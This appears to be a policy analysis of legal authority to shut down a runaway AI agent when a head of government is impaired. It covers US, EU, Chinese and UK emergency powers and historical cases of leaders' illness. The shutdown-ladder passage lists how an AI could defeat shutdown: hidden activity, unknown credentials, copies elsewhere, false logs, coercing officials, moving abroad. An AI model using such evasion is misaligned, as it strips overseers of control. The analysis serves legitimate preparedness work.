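The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives its powers to the president, but a standing executive order from 2012 passes most of them to department heads. They can require companies to accept government contracts and fulfil them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. They can do most of this without the president, but he must approve a finding before they can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. Congress designed the act to make companies produce things, so a shutdown order would have to stretch it, perhaps by allocating a data centre's capacity to another user. The administration threatened to use the act against Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. Axios (2026) reported that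 in June Trump did not rule out using it, but said he was not sure he would have to.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then delegate to a department the power to block transactions involving foreign interests. In 2019, Trump declared such an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting American communications technology and delegated the resulting powers to the commerce secretary. The secretary could use those powers without involving an impaired president, provided that a president had renewed the emergency within the past year.

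The fit with AI is poor, though. According to the Harvard essay, the 2019 order targets imports and requires a foreign adversary, and the act itself forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. It would also be strange to treat an American company's runaway agent as a foreign threat. And officials would be using the act only months after February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had based on emergency powers.

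Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close any facility for wire communication, or put it under government control, once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. The radio provision also applies in a disaster or other national emergency. Congress wrote the wire provision with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and whether it covers the modern internet, let alone a data centre, is open to argument. Section 706 is still the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down the whole network. Nobody else can make the proclamation while the president is unconscious, unless someone has lawfully become acting president.

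A cabinet secretary can use the narrower power at any hour, but the broader one may be unavailable when a president collapses. This is a sensible safeguard against a reckless deputy, though it means a secretary acting alone has to rely on a law about exports or defence contracts.

A secretary also has less independence in practice than in law. The June letter needed only Lutnick's name, but the president was reportedly behind it. An official who is used to clearing such decisions with the White House may hesitate when nobody there can answer. A president who is awake but confused could also tell the secretary to withdraw such a letter, or dismiss the secretary.

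### Six ways to stop a system, and why cutting the power may fail

Whoever signs a shutdown order, someone else has to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and costliest at the top.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
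|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
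| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force networks to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the machines on, or the agent moves to machines abroad |

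In the invented case, the cloud provider on the fourth rung is now waiting for an order. Everyone on the ladder up to that point works for a private company, and any of them might be asleep, ill or deceived. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could make all the lower rungs fail together by coercing the people who would order a shutdown, feeding them false logs, or attacking the computers that would carry out the order.

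The case for the sixth rung rests on a scenario less extreme than a threat to civilisation, since in an emergency of that scale officials might simply disregard the law. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments described as consulting fees. The developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Officials know roughly what they want to switch off, and the danger is serious but not grave enough for everyone to forget about legal authority. A leader's absence would also do the most harm in this kind of emergency, because subordinates would be reluctant to improvise.

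Even then, Colgan and colleagues conclude, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials may struggle to find the right building, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one and so can happen at smaller, less visible sites. Once they have found it, disconnecting it from the grid may have no immediate effect. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

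Federal emergency powers over electricity are meant to maintain the power supply. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order generators to run and lines to connect during a shortage, without the president's involvement. A separate section on attacks on the grid allows wider emergency measures, but only to protect or restore the grid, and only after the president has identified a grid emergency in writing. A data centre full of stolen hospital passwords may not be harming the grid, so these powers may not cover shutting it down.

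Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to compel an unwilling firm, and that cutting power from the grid is a weak backstop at best. Courts have one advantage when leaders are impaired, because any of several judges may be able to hear an urgent application. The government's lawyers would still need evidence, a defendant and somebody authorised to instruct them. Colgan and colleagues also caution that a shutdown is unlikely to work, whoever has the authority to order it, if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

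### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has explicit power to have a general-purpose model recalled, which American officials lack. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a recall, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company, which would be harder to arrange on a weekend night. The Commission's 27 members decide collectively, so the illness of one commissioner, or even the president, need not block a decision.

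The power is aimed at companies that supply models and does not clearly cover a cloud provider that only rents machines to a runaway agent. Early warning may also be slow. The EU's code of practice for model suppliers allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

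China includes AI in its general emergency management system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a risk to monitor. Guidelines issued that September set four severity levels for incidents at generative AI services and describe how providers should prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond, and review their response. Most of this is advice to companies, and Zhang and colleagues judge that measures to prevent catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

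In China, the authority to compel action comes from older laws. Under the Emergency Response Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the gravest emergencies under the premier's leadership, while local governments handle smaller ones. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council decides on or approves the restriction. Regulators can also order a generative AI service to suspend operations for serious breaches of the rules. On paper, then, Chinese officials have more ways to stop a system than American officials do, and the strongest of these powers belong to the State Council, which has several senior members. It is much harder to know from outside how the State Council would act overnight if the premier were impaired, and the Communist Party's leaders would probably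 want to make such a big decision themselves.

The United Kingdom relies on general emergency law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. If waiting for the King to act would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. The minister must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including prohibiting an activity, so they could in principle require a data centre to stop running a system. Ministers have been wary of the act, and used other legislation to respond to the pandemic in 2020.

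The British arrangement has an advantage over the American one in an emergency when the leader is impaired. The senior ministers who can sign emergency regulations include the prime minister and every secretary of state, well over a dozen people, and none of them needs the prime minister's signature. To balance this broad authority, the act makes the regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

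## How a leader's impairment is noticed or hidden

A British secretary of state can sign emergency regulations without the prime minister, and an American commerce secretary can restrict an export while the president is in surgery. Neither is likely to step in for a sick leader without being told about the illness. The first people to know are usually a spouse, a doctor, a bodyguard and one or two aides, who all have reasons to keep it secret.

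A leader's spouse wants to protect the leader and the leader's reputation. A doctor has a duty of confidentiality and may also work for the leader. Aides may lose their influence or their jobs if power passes to someone else. *Stricken Before Election* (Barr and Pappas, 2022) studied six American presidents, one of them out of office, who had health crises before an election. All six hid their condition or played it down, which Barr and Pappas attribute more to worries about winning than to a wish for privacy. Doctors who spoke up could be pushed aside. After Dwight Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, the cardiologist Paul Dudley White advised him not to run again, and Eisenhower's circle gradually eased White off the medical team.

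There are also better reasons to be discreet, since a hostile government might take advantage of a leader's collapse. But whoever hides an illness has to decide which problems reach the patient and who handles the rest.

### Woodrow Wilson, 1919

On 2 October 1919, while President Woodrow Wilson was trying to persuade the Senate to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, he had a stroke that paralysed his left side. His wife Edith, his doctor Cary Grayson and his secretary Joseph Tumulty controlled who and what reached him. Edith Wilson later wrote that she never made a decision on public affairs, only on "what was important and what was not" and when to tell her husband. Even by that account, she decided whether he would hear of an emergency in time. *When a secret president ran the country* (Markel, 2015) concludes that she was in effect the chief executive.

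At a Cabinet meeting on 6 October, the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, suggested that Vice President Thomas Marshall take over. Grayson refused to sign a declaration of disability and insisted that Wilson's mind was "not only clear but very active", as Klein recounts. Marshall would act only if Congress declared the office vacant and Edith Wilson and Grayson, the two people least willing to raise the question, certified the president's inability in writing. Lansing kept calling Cabinet meetings, and Wilson forced him out the following February.

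In December, suspicious senators used the kidnapping of an American consular agent in Mexico as an excuse to visit Wilson. Smithsonian magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House* describes how Grayson put the visitors' chairs in good light and left the bed in shadow. Edith Wilson covered her husband's paralysed side with a blanket, and Tumulty put the Senate's report on Mexico within reach of his good hand. Senator Albert Fall, who had shouted on the Senate floor that Mrs Wilson was president, told reporters afterwards that Wilson seemed "in excellent trim, both mentally and physically". Wilson was lucid that afternoon, but he had good days and bad days, and the senators could learn little about the bad ones from a short visit prepared in advance.

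The Senate rejected the treaty by 38 votes to 53 in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when the 49 to 35 vote was seven short of the necessary two-thirds. How far Wilson's illness was to blame is disputed. *Woodrow Wilson The treaty fight in the united states 1919 1920* argues that Wilson, sick and isolated, could no longer grasp political realities. It adds that Tumulty drafted the public letter of January 1920 in which Wilson made the League a party issue. But many senators objected to the treaty's Article 10, as Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* points out, and a healthy Wilson might also have refused to compromise. His own party could not tell whether it was dealing with his convictions or the effects of his stroke, because almost nobody was allowed to talk to him.

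### Winston Churchill, 1953

The British prime minister Winston Churchill, then 78, had a stroke on 23 June 1953. His expected successor, Anthony Eden, was also seriously ill. The official explanation was "mental fatigue", according to New Statesman (2021), and the Chancellor, Rab Butler, effectively became acting prime minister. Newspaper owners agreed to keep the stroke secret. Churchill's son-in-law, Christopher Soames, took over much of the daily management in Downing Street, according to the International Churchill Society.

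For most of a month, Churchill's private secretary Jock Colville and his colleagues dealt with requests from ministers who were "entirely ignorant of the Prime Minister's incapacity", as Colville put it in an account quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medical mystery Winston Churchill's most secret battle* (2017). A minister who asked Downing Street for a decision could therefore get one without knowing who had made it. Churchill told President Eisenhower about his stroke in a letter of 1 July, so Eisenhower knew more than some British ministers did. The Churchill Archives Centre holds a copy of the letter, marked "most secret and personal". The Inquirer article is wrong to say that Eisenhower knew nothing of Churchill's strokes when the two men met in December.

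Churchill recovered well enough to give a strong speech to his party in October, and he stayed in office until 1955. The concealment did little obvious damage, partly because Butler, Soames and Colville were capable and partly because no emergency that summer seems to have required him to decide personally within hours.

### Yuri Andropov, 1983

The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov was ill during a much more dangerous period. His kidneys failed in February 1983, three months after he took power, and he needed regular dialysis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. By early October Andropov was in a hospital outside Moscow, where he spent most of his time until he died on 9 February 1984. In November, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in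 East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

When Andropov missed the Red Square parade on 7 November, officials said he had a cold. People who visited him described his mind as clear, so the main problems seem to have been his physical weakness and limited access to him. He worked on papers that aides brought to his bed, and other governments had to guess who would make decisions if an alert went wrong.

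One of those aides, Arkady Volsky, later described colleagues overruling Andropov without his knowledge. He said Andropov added a paragraph to a speech for the Central Committee's December meeting, proposing that Mikhail Gorbachev chair the Politburo, the party's ruling group, in his absence, but the text that members received omitted it. This is one man's recollection from years later. If it is accurate, Andropov tried to hand over some of his power and the people around him prevented it. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025), in *Mental incapacity in high office*, expect this sort of concealment to be worse in authoritarian states, where any legal safeguards are easier to subvert.

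### Lloyd Austin, January 2024

The best-documented case concerns Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary under President Joe Biden. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) interviewed 44 witnesses under oath and examined his medical records. The Pentagon had already published its own shorter review, the Department of Defense's *Unclassified Summary of 30-Day Review* (2024). Austin's chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, ordered that review, although she was involved in the events.

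US defence secretary Lloyd Austin had surgery for prostate cancer under general anaesthetic on 22 December 2023. He transferred some of his powers to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, for 36 hours, but told her only that he was taking the day off. She did not ask why, because secretaries often handed over powers when they would be out of contact. By law, a deputy becomes acting secretary automatically when the secretary cannot do the job, but neither Hicks nor the senior staff realised this had happened.

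On the evening of 1 January, Austin was in severe pain at home and called a bodyguard to ask for an ambulance. The bodyguard said that Austin asked for no lights or sirens and said "we're not notifying anybody". Austin denied giving either instruction, but the inspector general found that the weight of the evidence supported the bodyguard. At 7:42 p.m. the staff sent a routine email about Austin's movements that contained the code word for Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington. Three minutes later they sent another that said only "unscheduled event", and later recalled the first.

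The news then spread in an order that had little to do with who might need to act.

| Who | When they learned that Austin was in hospital |
|---|---|
| His bodyguards | Evening of 1 January |
| His junior military assistant | Early hours of 2 January |
| His senior military assistant, Lieutenant General Ronald Clark | About 2 p.m. on 2 January |
| His chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Afternoon of 2 January |
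| The head of the Army's criminal investigators | About 2:35 p.m. on 2 January |
| His deputy, Kathleen Hicks | 1:56 p.m. on 4 January |
| The White House chief of staff and national security adviser | Afternoon of 4 January |
| Congress and the public | 5 January |

On 2 January doctors moved Austin to intensive care, and at 2:22 p.m. his staff transferred his powers to Hicks. The text message she received gave no reason, and she did not learn it for almost 48 hours. She was on leave in Puerto Rico but had secure communications with her, and she dealt with one request within five minutes while walking down a street in San Juan. On the morning of 4 January, according to Hicks, Austin's staff told hers that he was reading his intelligence briefings. Other witnesses said that the staff had combined the briefings for 2 to 6 January into a single bundle of 300 to 500 pages.

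No single person concealed all this. Medical privacy law kept the doctors from speaking freely, and the staff were reluctant to pry. Some staff believed the White House already knew because its medical unit had been told, but the unit had not passed the news on. Magsamen, who was at home with flu, texted colleagues on 3 January that Austin "can't just go totally dark on his staff". A presidential directive required the Pentagon to telephone the White House within minutes if a Cabinet member became incapacitated, but it did not define "incapacitated".

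The Department of Defense's review found no sign of "ill intent". Military Times' *Watchdog Pentagon chief's secret hospital stay unnecessarily risky* (2025) reported that the inspector general found no harm to operations but concluded that the risks to national defence "were increased unnecessarily". The riskiest period was probably the 18 hours between Austin's arrival at the hospital and the transfer. He still had all his powers but was in severe pain, and on the morning of 2 January he received medicines that could affect his thinking. Austin maintained that he could think and speak throughout, but a person answering an urgent request would have had no independent way to check that.

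Austin took back his powers on the evening of 5 January without consulting his doctors. On 6 and 8 January he had procedures under moderate sedation. The forms he signed beforehand advised against demanding mental activity for 24 hours afterwards. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone considered another transfer of his powers. On 11 February he told his deputy chief of staff at 1:25 p.m. that he was returning to hospital, but the weight of the evidence indicates that he did not order a transfer until about 4:30. The delay lasted about three hours, half the decision window in the invented case, even though the problems in January were already known.

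### Donald Trump in 2020 and Joe Biden

President Donald Trump announced on 2 October 2020 that he had COVID-19, and he went to Walter Reed that day. Barr and Pappas report that his blood oxygen fell, he needed supplemental oxygen, and doctors gave him the steroid dexamethasone. His physician, Sean Conley, later admitted playing down the severity of the illness in public to keep an upbeat tone. Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, disclosed in 2021 that Trump had tested positive on 26 September 2020, before several public events, and had then reportedly tested negative.

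Trump kept his powers throughout his hospital stay, which ended on 5 October. The record is fairly clear that his team understated how ill he was, but it does not establish that the illness or the steroid impaired his decisions. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and former officials, and it includes nothing comparable to the sworn testimony and medical records in Austin's case.

The dispute over Joe Biden is about his mental capacity over months or years. In February 2024 his doctor, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty. That month Robert Hur, the special counsel investigating his handling of classified documents, wrote that a jury would probably see an "elderly man with a poor memory". Hur was assessing a possible prosecution and did not examine Biden medically. After faltering in a debate in June, Biden withdrew from the election but served out his term. Smith and colleagues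 note later reports that aides had concealed signs of apparent cognitive decline.

In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a report that accused Biden's aides of hiding his decline and questioned the validity of documents signed with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. O'Connor and two senior aides had refused to answer the committee's questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. The report established that aides closely controlled access to Biden, but it did not establish a medical diagnosis or show that they had issued any particular order without his approval. Democrats on the committee rejected its conclusions, and Biden said he had made the decisions himself.

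A committee with subpoena power and months to investigate could not determine what Biden was capable of, so an official on duty at 3 a.m. cannot be expected to judge another leader's capacity. The official needs to rely on something easier to observe.

### How common impairment is

The best-known research on how often leaders are impaired is a 2006 paper by three psychiatrists at Duke University, Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz. They read biographical material on the first 37 US presidents and compared it with the criteria in the standard American diagnostic manual. Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018) describes their three tests. The symptoms had to meet the definition of a disorder, persist, and change the president's personality, relationships or capacity for work in ways that other people noticed.

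BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president* reports that, by these tests, 18 of the 37 presidents (49 per cent) had a mental disorder at some point in their lives, which the researchers said was in line with national rates. Ten (27 per cent) were affected in office. In most of those ten cases the disorder "probably impaired job performance", according to the paper, as quoted in History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions*. Franklin Pierce, for example, lost his son in a railway accident just before his inauguration and seems to have become severely depressed.

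Diagnosing from biographies is unreliable. Biographers choose which letters and anecdotes to include, and symptoms are more likely to turn up in presidents who left more papers. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule, adopted in 1973, bars psychiatrists from diagnosing public figures they have not examined. When Swartz asked the association about his own paper, he learned that it should not have made diagnoses but had qualified its conclusions enough to be acceptable. He also warned that "you can't connect mental illness with a lack of fitness" for office.

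The 27 per cent includes people who worked through depression for years and leaves out impairment from anaesthetics, injuries and long flights, so it is not the chance that a president will be unable to decide on a given night. Other studies have similar limits. *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* describes an informal parliamentary survey from 2008 in which one in five members had personal experience of a mental health problem. It also cites a biographical study of 46 national leaders in which 85 per cent showed some psychopathology, a result that may be due as much to broad criteria as to the leaders' mental health.

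None of these studies measures how many hours a year a leader is out of action, which emergency planners would need to know. Austin's powers passed to his deputy three times in less than eight weeks. His cancer treatment is only one case, so it can't give a general rate, but it suggests that such gaps can come in clusters.

### Signals that need no diagnosis

Austin's staff finally transferred his powers because they could not get a secure telephone into the intensive care unit. Clark told investigators he would describe this as "a trigger" rather than a decision. Nobody had to judge the secretary's mental state or even know what was wrong with him. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General wants more such triggers and suggests emergency calls, ambulance journeys, emergency room visits and hospital admissions, all of which a bodyguard can recognise without medical training.

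A trigger only works if the leader cannot cancel it. Austin's bodyguard knew about the ambulance before any other staff, but he kept quiet because he believed he had been told to. A better rule would require him to call a designated duty officer, who would tell the deputy that the secretary might be unavailable, without giving medical details. In the invented case, a call when the head of government fell at 23:00 would have alerted his deputy three hours before the engineers found the runaway agent.

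Changes in a leader's routine can also be warnings. Austin cancelled two days of meetings, and his staff held back his briefings. By December 1919, Lansing had not consulted Wilson since September. Such changes can have innocent explanations, so they are better treated as reasons to check on a leader than to replace one.

One way to check is to ask the leader a set question and require an answer within a set time. In the invented case, the duty officer might ask the head of government whether to suspend the agent's accounts at the cloud provider, and give him ten minutes to reply in person. If he did not reply for any reason, such as being asleep, under anaesthetic or out of range, the next official on the list would decide that one question. Nobody would have to accuse him of being ill. The missed deadline would not show that he was legally "unable" to hold office, which is a separate and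 harder matter.

A confused person can still say yes, so the officer should also ask the leader to explain what the order would stop and what might go wrong. A second official should listen and record the answer. The officer should ask without warning, since Wilson's household needed only a few hours to prepare him for the senators. The officer should also ask again before each new order, because someone with a head injury may answer well at 03:00 and badly at 05:00. Mistaking a leader's brief absence from the telephone for impairment does little harm if the deputy receives only a narrow, reversible power and gives it back when the leader answers.

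The check would not detect a leader who has a conflict of interest or is acting under threat, because such a leader could still answer promptly and sensibly. It also depends on a junior official being willing to stop waiting for the boss. Magsamen had more authority than most aides and was plainly worried, yet she waited two days before telling Hicks or the White House.

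## Transferring a president's powers under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment transfers all of a president's powers to the vice president at once, whereas passing on a set question that a leader has not answered transfers only one decision. The original Constitution provided for a president's "inability" but gave no way of establishing it, so Vice President Marshall had no procedure to follow in 1919. Congress proposed the amendment in 1965, and the states ratified it in 1967. Section 3 covers a president who steps aside voluntarily, and Section 4 covers one who cannot or will not. Under both, the vice president exercises the powers of the office as acting president, while the president keeps the title.

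### Section 3: the president steps aside

The president transfers his powers by stating in writing that he is "unable to discharge the powers and duties" of the presidency. He sends the letter to the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, who presides over the Senate when the vice president is absent. He takes the powers back by sending a second letter. Neale (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, explains that the president needs nobody's consent to return and can name in advance the hour when the transfer begins. The easy return was meant to encourage presidents to use the procedure. Representative Emanuel Celler told the House in 1965 that "the President is assured of his return to office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024).

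Three presidents have used Section 3, each for a medical procedure.

| Date | President | Acting president | Procedure | Length of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Ronald Reagan | George H. W. Bush | Surgery to remove a polyp from the large intestine | Almost eight hours |
| June 2002 | George W. Bush | Dick Cheney | Colonoscopy | Just over two hours |
| July 2007 | George W. Bush | Dick Cheney | Colonoscopy | Just over two hours |
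| November 2021 | Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | Colonoscopy | 85 minutes |

In his letter, Reagan denied that he was using Section 3, because he did not want to set a precedent that would bind later presidents having short operations. Most scholars think he used it anyway, since he had no other legal way to hand over his powers. That evening in hospital, his chief of staff and his counsel asked whether he felt well enough to resume. He said he did and signed the second letter. Section 3 does not require a medical check before a president resumes his powers, but Bush's doctor was more careful in 2002. Bush woke at 7:31 a.m. but did not take his powers back until 9:24, after an examination, because the doctor wanted to be sure the sedative had worn off.

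All four transfers were scheduled, and none is known to have coincided with an emergency. The only public record of what Cheney did as acting president in 2007 appears to be a letter he wrote to his grandchildren. So there is good evidence that the powers can be transferred smoothly when everyone has had time to prepare, but almost none about how an acting president would handle a hard decision at short notice.

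Section 3 could still help in an AI emergency if a president knew that he would soon be unable to carry out his duties. Neale thinks the provision may extend to absence from the country, so it might also cover a long flight with poor communications. But it depends on the president being aware and competent when he signs the declaration.

### Section 4: other people decide

Nobody has ever invoked Section 4. Doing so requires the vice president and at least eight of the fifteen heads of the executive departments. Other senior officials who often attend Cabinet meetings, such as the president's chief of staff, have no vote. Congress may by law create another body to act with the vice president in the Cabinet's place, but it never has.

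| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | Who has the powers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vice president and eight department heads write to the Speaker and the president pro tempore that the president is unable to do the job | No limit | The president, until the letter takes effect |
| Objection | The president writes to the same two people that no inability exists | Any time he chooses | The vice president |
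| Reply | The vice president and eight department heads repeat their declaration | Four days after the objection | The vice president |
| Decision | Each house of Congress votes, with two-thirds of those voting needed to keep the vice president in charge | 21 days, after up to 48 hours to assemble if Congress is not in session | The vice president |

The president gets his powers back if the vice president and the department heads do not reply in time, if either house falls short of two-thirds, or if Congress lets the 21 days run out. The dispute can therefore last at most 27 days from his objection. Representative Richard Poff, one of the drafters, thought Congress might deliberately let the time expire to restore a president without publicly rebuking the vice president. A president who loses the vote remains president and can object again, which starts the process over.

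It is unsettled when the first letter takes effect. The Peter Gruber Rule of Law Clinic at Yale Law School, which updated its guide to the amendment in 2026, holds that the vice president becomes acting president once the letter is sent, whether or not anyone has received it. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) gives the same reading. Neale reads the text as suggesting that the Speaker and the president pro tempore must receive the letter first, though it could probably reach them electronically, and thinks they might issue an acknowledgement. The difference is trivial in daytime, but at 4 a.m. on a Saturday it might be several hours if "receive" means that someone has opened the message.

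The amendment is also awkwardly worded on who holds power during the four days after a president objects. The clinic treats the vice president as remaining in charge, and Neale agrees that the wording "arguably" makes the president wait. In an emergency, who holds power in those days matters more than anything Congress does, because any damage from a runaway AI system would be done long before the House could vote.

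### Three readings of "unable"

The drafters deliberately left "unable" undefined so that later officials could deal with unforeseen circumstances. Senator Birch Bayh, the main drafter, gave the example of a president who lost consciousness for half an hour "when missiles were flying toward this country". Even an inability that short would be enough if the decision could not wait. Bayh also told the Senate that "unable" meant an impairment of the president's faculties that left him unable to make or communicate decisions about his own competence.

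The Yale clinic identifies three readings of Section 4 in calls to use it over the past decade. The narrowest requires a diagnosed medical condition. Vice President Mike Pence took roughly this view in January 2021, when House members urged him to act against President Trump after the attack on the Capitol. A wider reading lets officials infer a medical inability from a president's conduct without a formal diagnosis. Under the widest reading, a president is unable whenever the vice president and eight department heads declare it, even if there is no medical condition.

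The clinic prefers the middle reading. It thinks a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions, or repeated incoherence, might be enough if the officials had properly consulted medical experts who knew the president's condition. A single episode without a diagnosis would probably not be enough. The clinic rejects the widest reading because it would turn Section 4 into a vote of no confidence, which the drafters did not intend. A court would probably not settle the matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), the officials and Congress would probably have the final say, since the Supreme Court has been reluctant to decide questions that the Constitution assigns to other branches.

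The middle reading covers more kinds of impairment than its name suggests. The clinic would count a kidnapped president, and one whose conflict of interest kept him from acting for the country in a particular situation. A president with a large personal stake in the company whose model was out of control might qualify, though the clinic thinks evidence of corruption alone would not be enough. A president who believed false information would be harder to include, because nothing would be wrong with his faculties.

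The hardest case in the guide is a president who is able to act but refuses. The clinic asks whether Section 4 could apply to a president who would not respond to an existential, time-sensitive threat, and leaves the question open. Officials might try to change his mind by privately threatening to use Section 4. Treating refusal as inability would be dangerous in an AI emergency, because a president who declines to shut down a widely used system may have judged, correctly, that the shutdown would kill more people than the AI. The Congressional Research Service cites a commentator's view that the drafters meant to exclude "poor judgment", and whether to shut down an AI system is a question of judgment.

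### Why it is hard to use

A president's department heads owe him their jobs. The drafters gave them this role because they were close to the president and likely to know how he was, but a commission at the University of Virginia's Miller Center concluded in 1988 that they would probably be too reluctant to admit in public that anything was wrong. The clinic knows of only one department head, the education secretary Betsy DeVos in 2021, who reportedly supported using Section 4. The president could also dismiss those he suspected of planning to sign. Acting secretaries would then take over their departments, and it is doubtful whether they may vote on using Section 4. The House Judiciary Committee's 1965 report said they could, but some senators questioned this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

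The amendment does not require any particular medical evidence, though the Senate Judiciary Committee assumed that officials would consult doctors familiar with the president's condition. In 1987 an aide wrote a memorandum describing Reagan as "inattentive and inept" and urging his new chief of staff, Howard Baker, to consider Section 4. Baker watched the president at a meeting, found him alert and dropped the idea. He may well have been right, but senators had also relied on a single meeting to satisfy themselves that Woodrow Wilson was fit.

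Nobody can act in the vice president's place under Section 4. Even a declaration signed by all fifteen department heads would have no effect without the vice president, who has reason to hesitate because he would gain the powers himself. Neale notes that vice presidents have historically been more timid than ambitious. If the vice presidency is vacant, as it was for about two months in 1973 and four months in 1974, nobody can use Section 4. The law names the Speaker as next in line but sets out no procedure for establishing that the president is unable to serve. Feerick (2016), in *Presidential inability*, points out that the amendment also does not provide for a disabled vice president. If a president died while the vice president was in a coma, the vice president would automatically become president.

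Scholars have proposed that Congress let the next official in line act with the Cabinet when there is no healthy vice president. Others argue that existing law already implies such a power, but it would be risky to rely on that untested argument at short notice.

The usual reply to these complaints is that Section 4 is supposed to be difficult to use. It transfers all of an elected president's powers, including command of the armed forces, to the vice president, one of the people who decided that he should lose them. An easier procedure would invite a coup by written declaration. The drafters therefore relied on officials likely to be loyal to the president, and required a two-thirds vote of both houses to keep his powers from him if he objects, although a simple majority of the House is enough to impeach him. The clinic accepts that needing the cooperation of the president's own allies makes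 Section 4 "extraordinarily difficult to invoke", but regards this as protection against frivolous or opportunistic use.

This is a strong argument for making the nine people hard to persuade, but not for making them hard to reach. The Senate committee expected its arrangement to allow "prompt action", and making department heads easier to telephone would not help an opportunist. But if eight of the fifteen are asleep, travelling or cut off, the other seven cannot act, even if they are sure that the president is unconscious.

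### The odds of getting nine people

A calculation with invented probabilities shows where the procedure is most fragile. It assumes that each of the fifteen department heads has the same probability of being reachable in time and agreeing to sign, independently of the others. The chance of at least eight signatures is the sum of the binomial probabilities for eight through fifteen. Multiplying that sum by the chance that the vice president is available and willing, here 0.9, gives the chance that the transfer happens.

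| Chance that each department head signs | Chance of at least eight signatures | Chance of a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Suppose each of the fifteen department heads has a 70 per cent chance of being available and the vice president has a 90 per cent chance. The Cabinet then fails to produce a majority one time in twenty. Raising every department head to 90 per cent adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of having both a Cabinet majority and the vice president, while raising only the vice president to 99 per cent adds about 8.5. Improving the Cabinet's availability alone cannot lift the combined chance above 90 per cent, because the vice president must also be available.

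Doubts about whether acting secretaries can sign reduce the chance of a transfer more than one might expect. If three departments have acting heads and the vice president wants eight signatures that nobody can challenge, all eight must come from the other twelve. If each of those twelve has a 0.7 chance of signing, the chance of getting at least eight signatures is 72 per cent, and the chance of a transfer drops to 65 per cent.

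The most optimistic assumption in the calculation is that department heads decide independently. They belong to the same party, talk to one another and may all wait to see who signs first. Suppose that on half of all such nights the Cabinet is ready to act and each member signs with probability 0.9, while on the other half it is nervous and each signs with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of a transfer falls from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent. An attack on communications would have a similar effect by making many members unreachable at the same time.

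### Representative Raskin's commission

In April 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a bill to create the alternative body that Section 4 allows. *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have congressional leaders of both parties choose eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former senior officials, such as presidents and secretaries of defence. The sixteen would elect a chair. No member could hold elected office, work for the federal government or serve in the armed forces.

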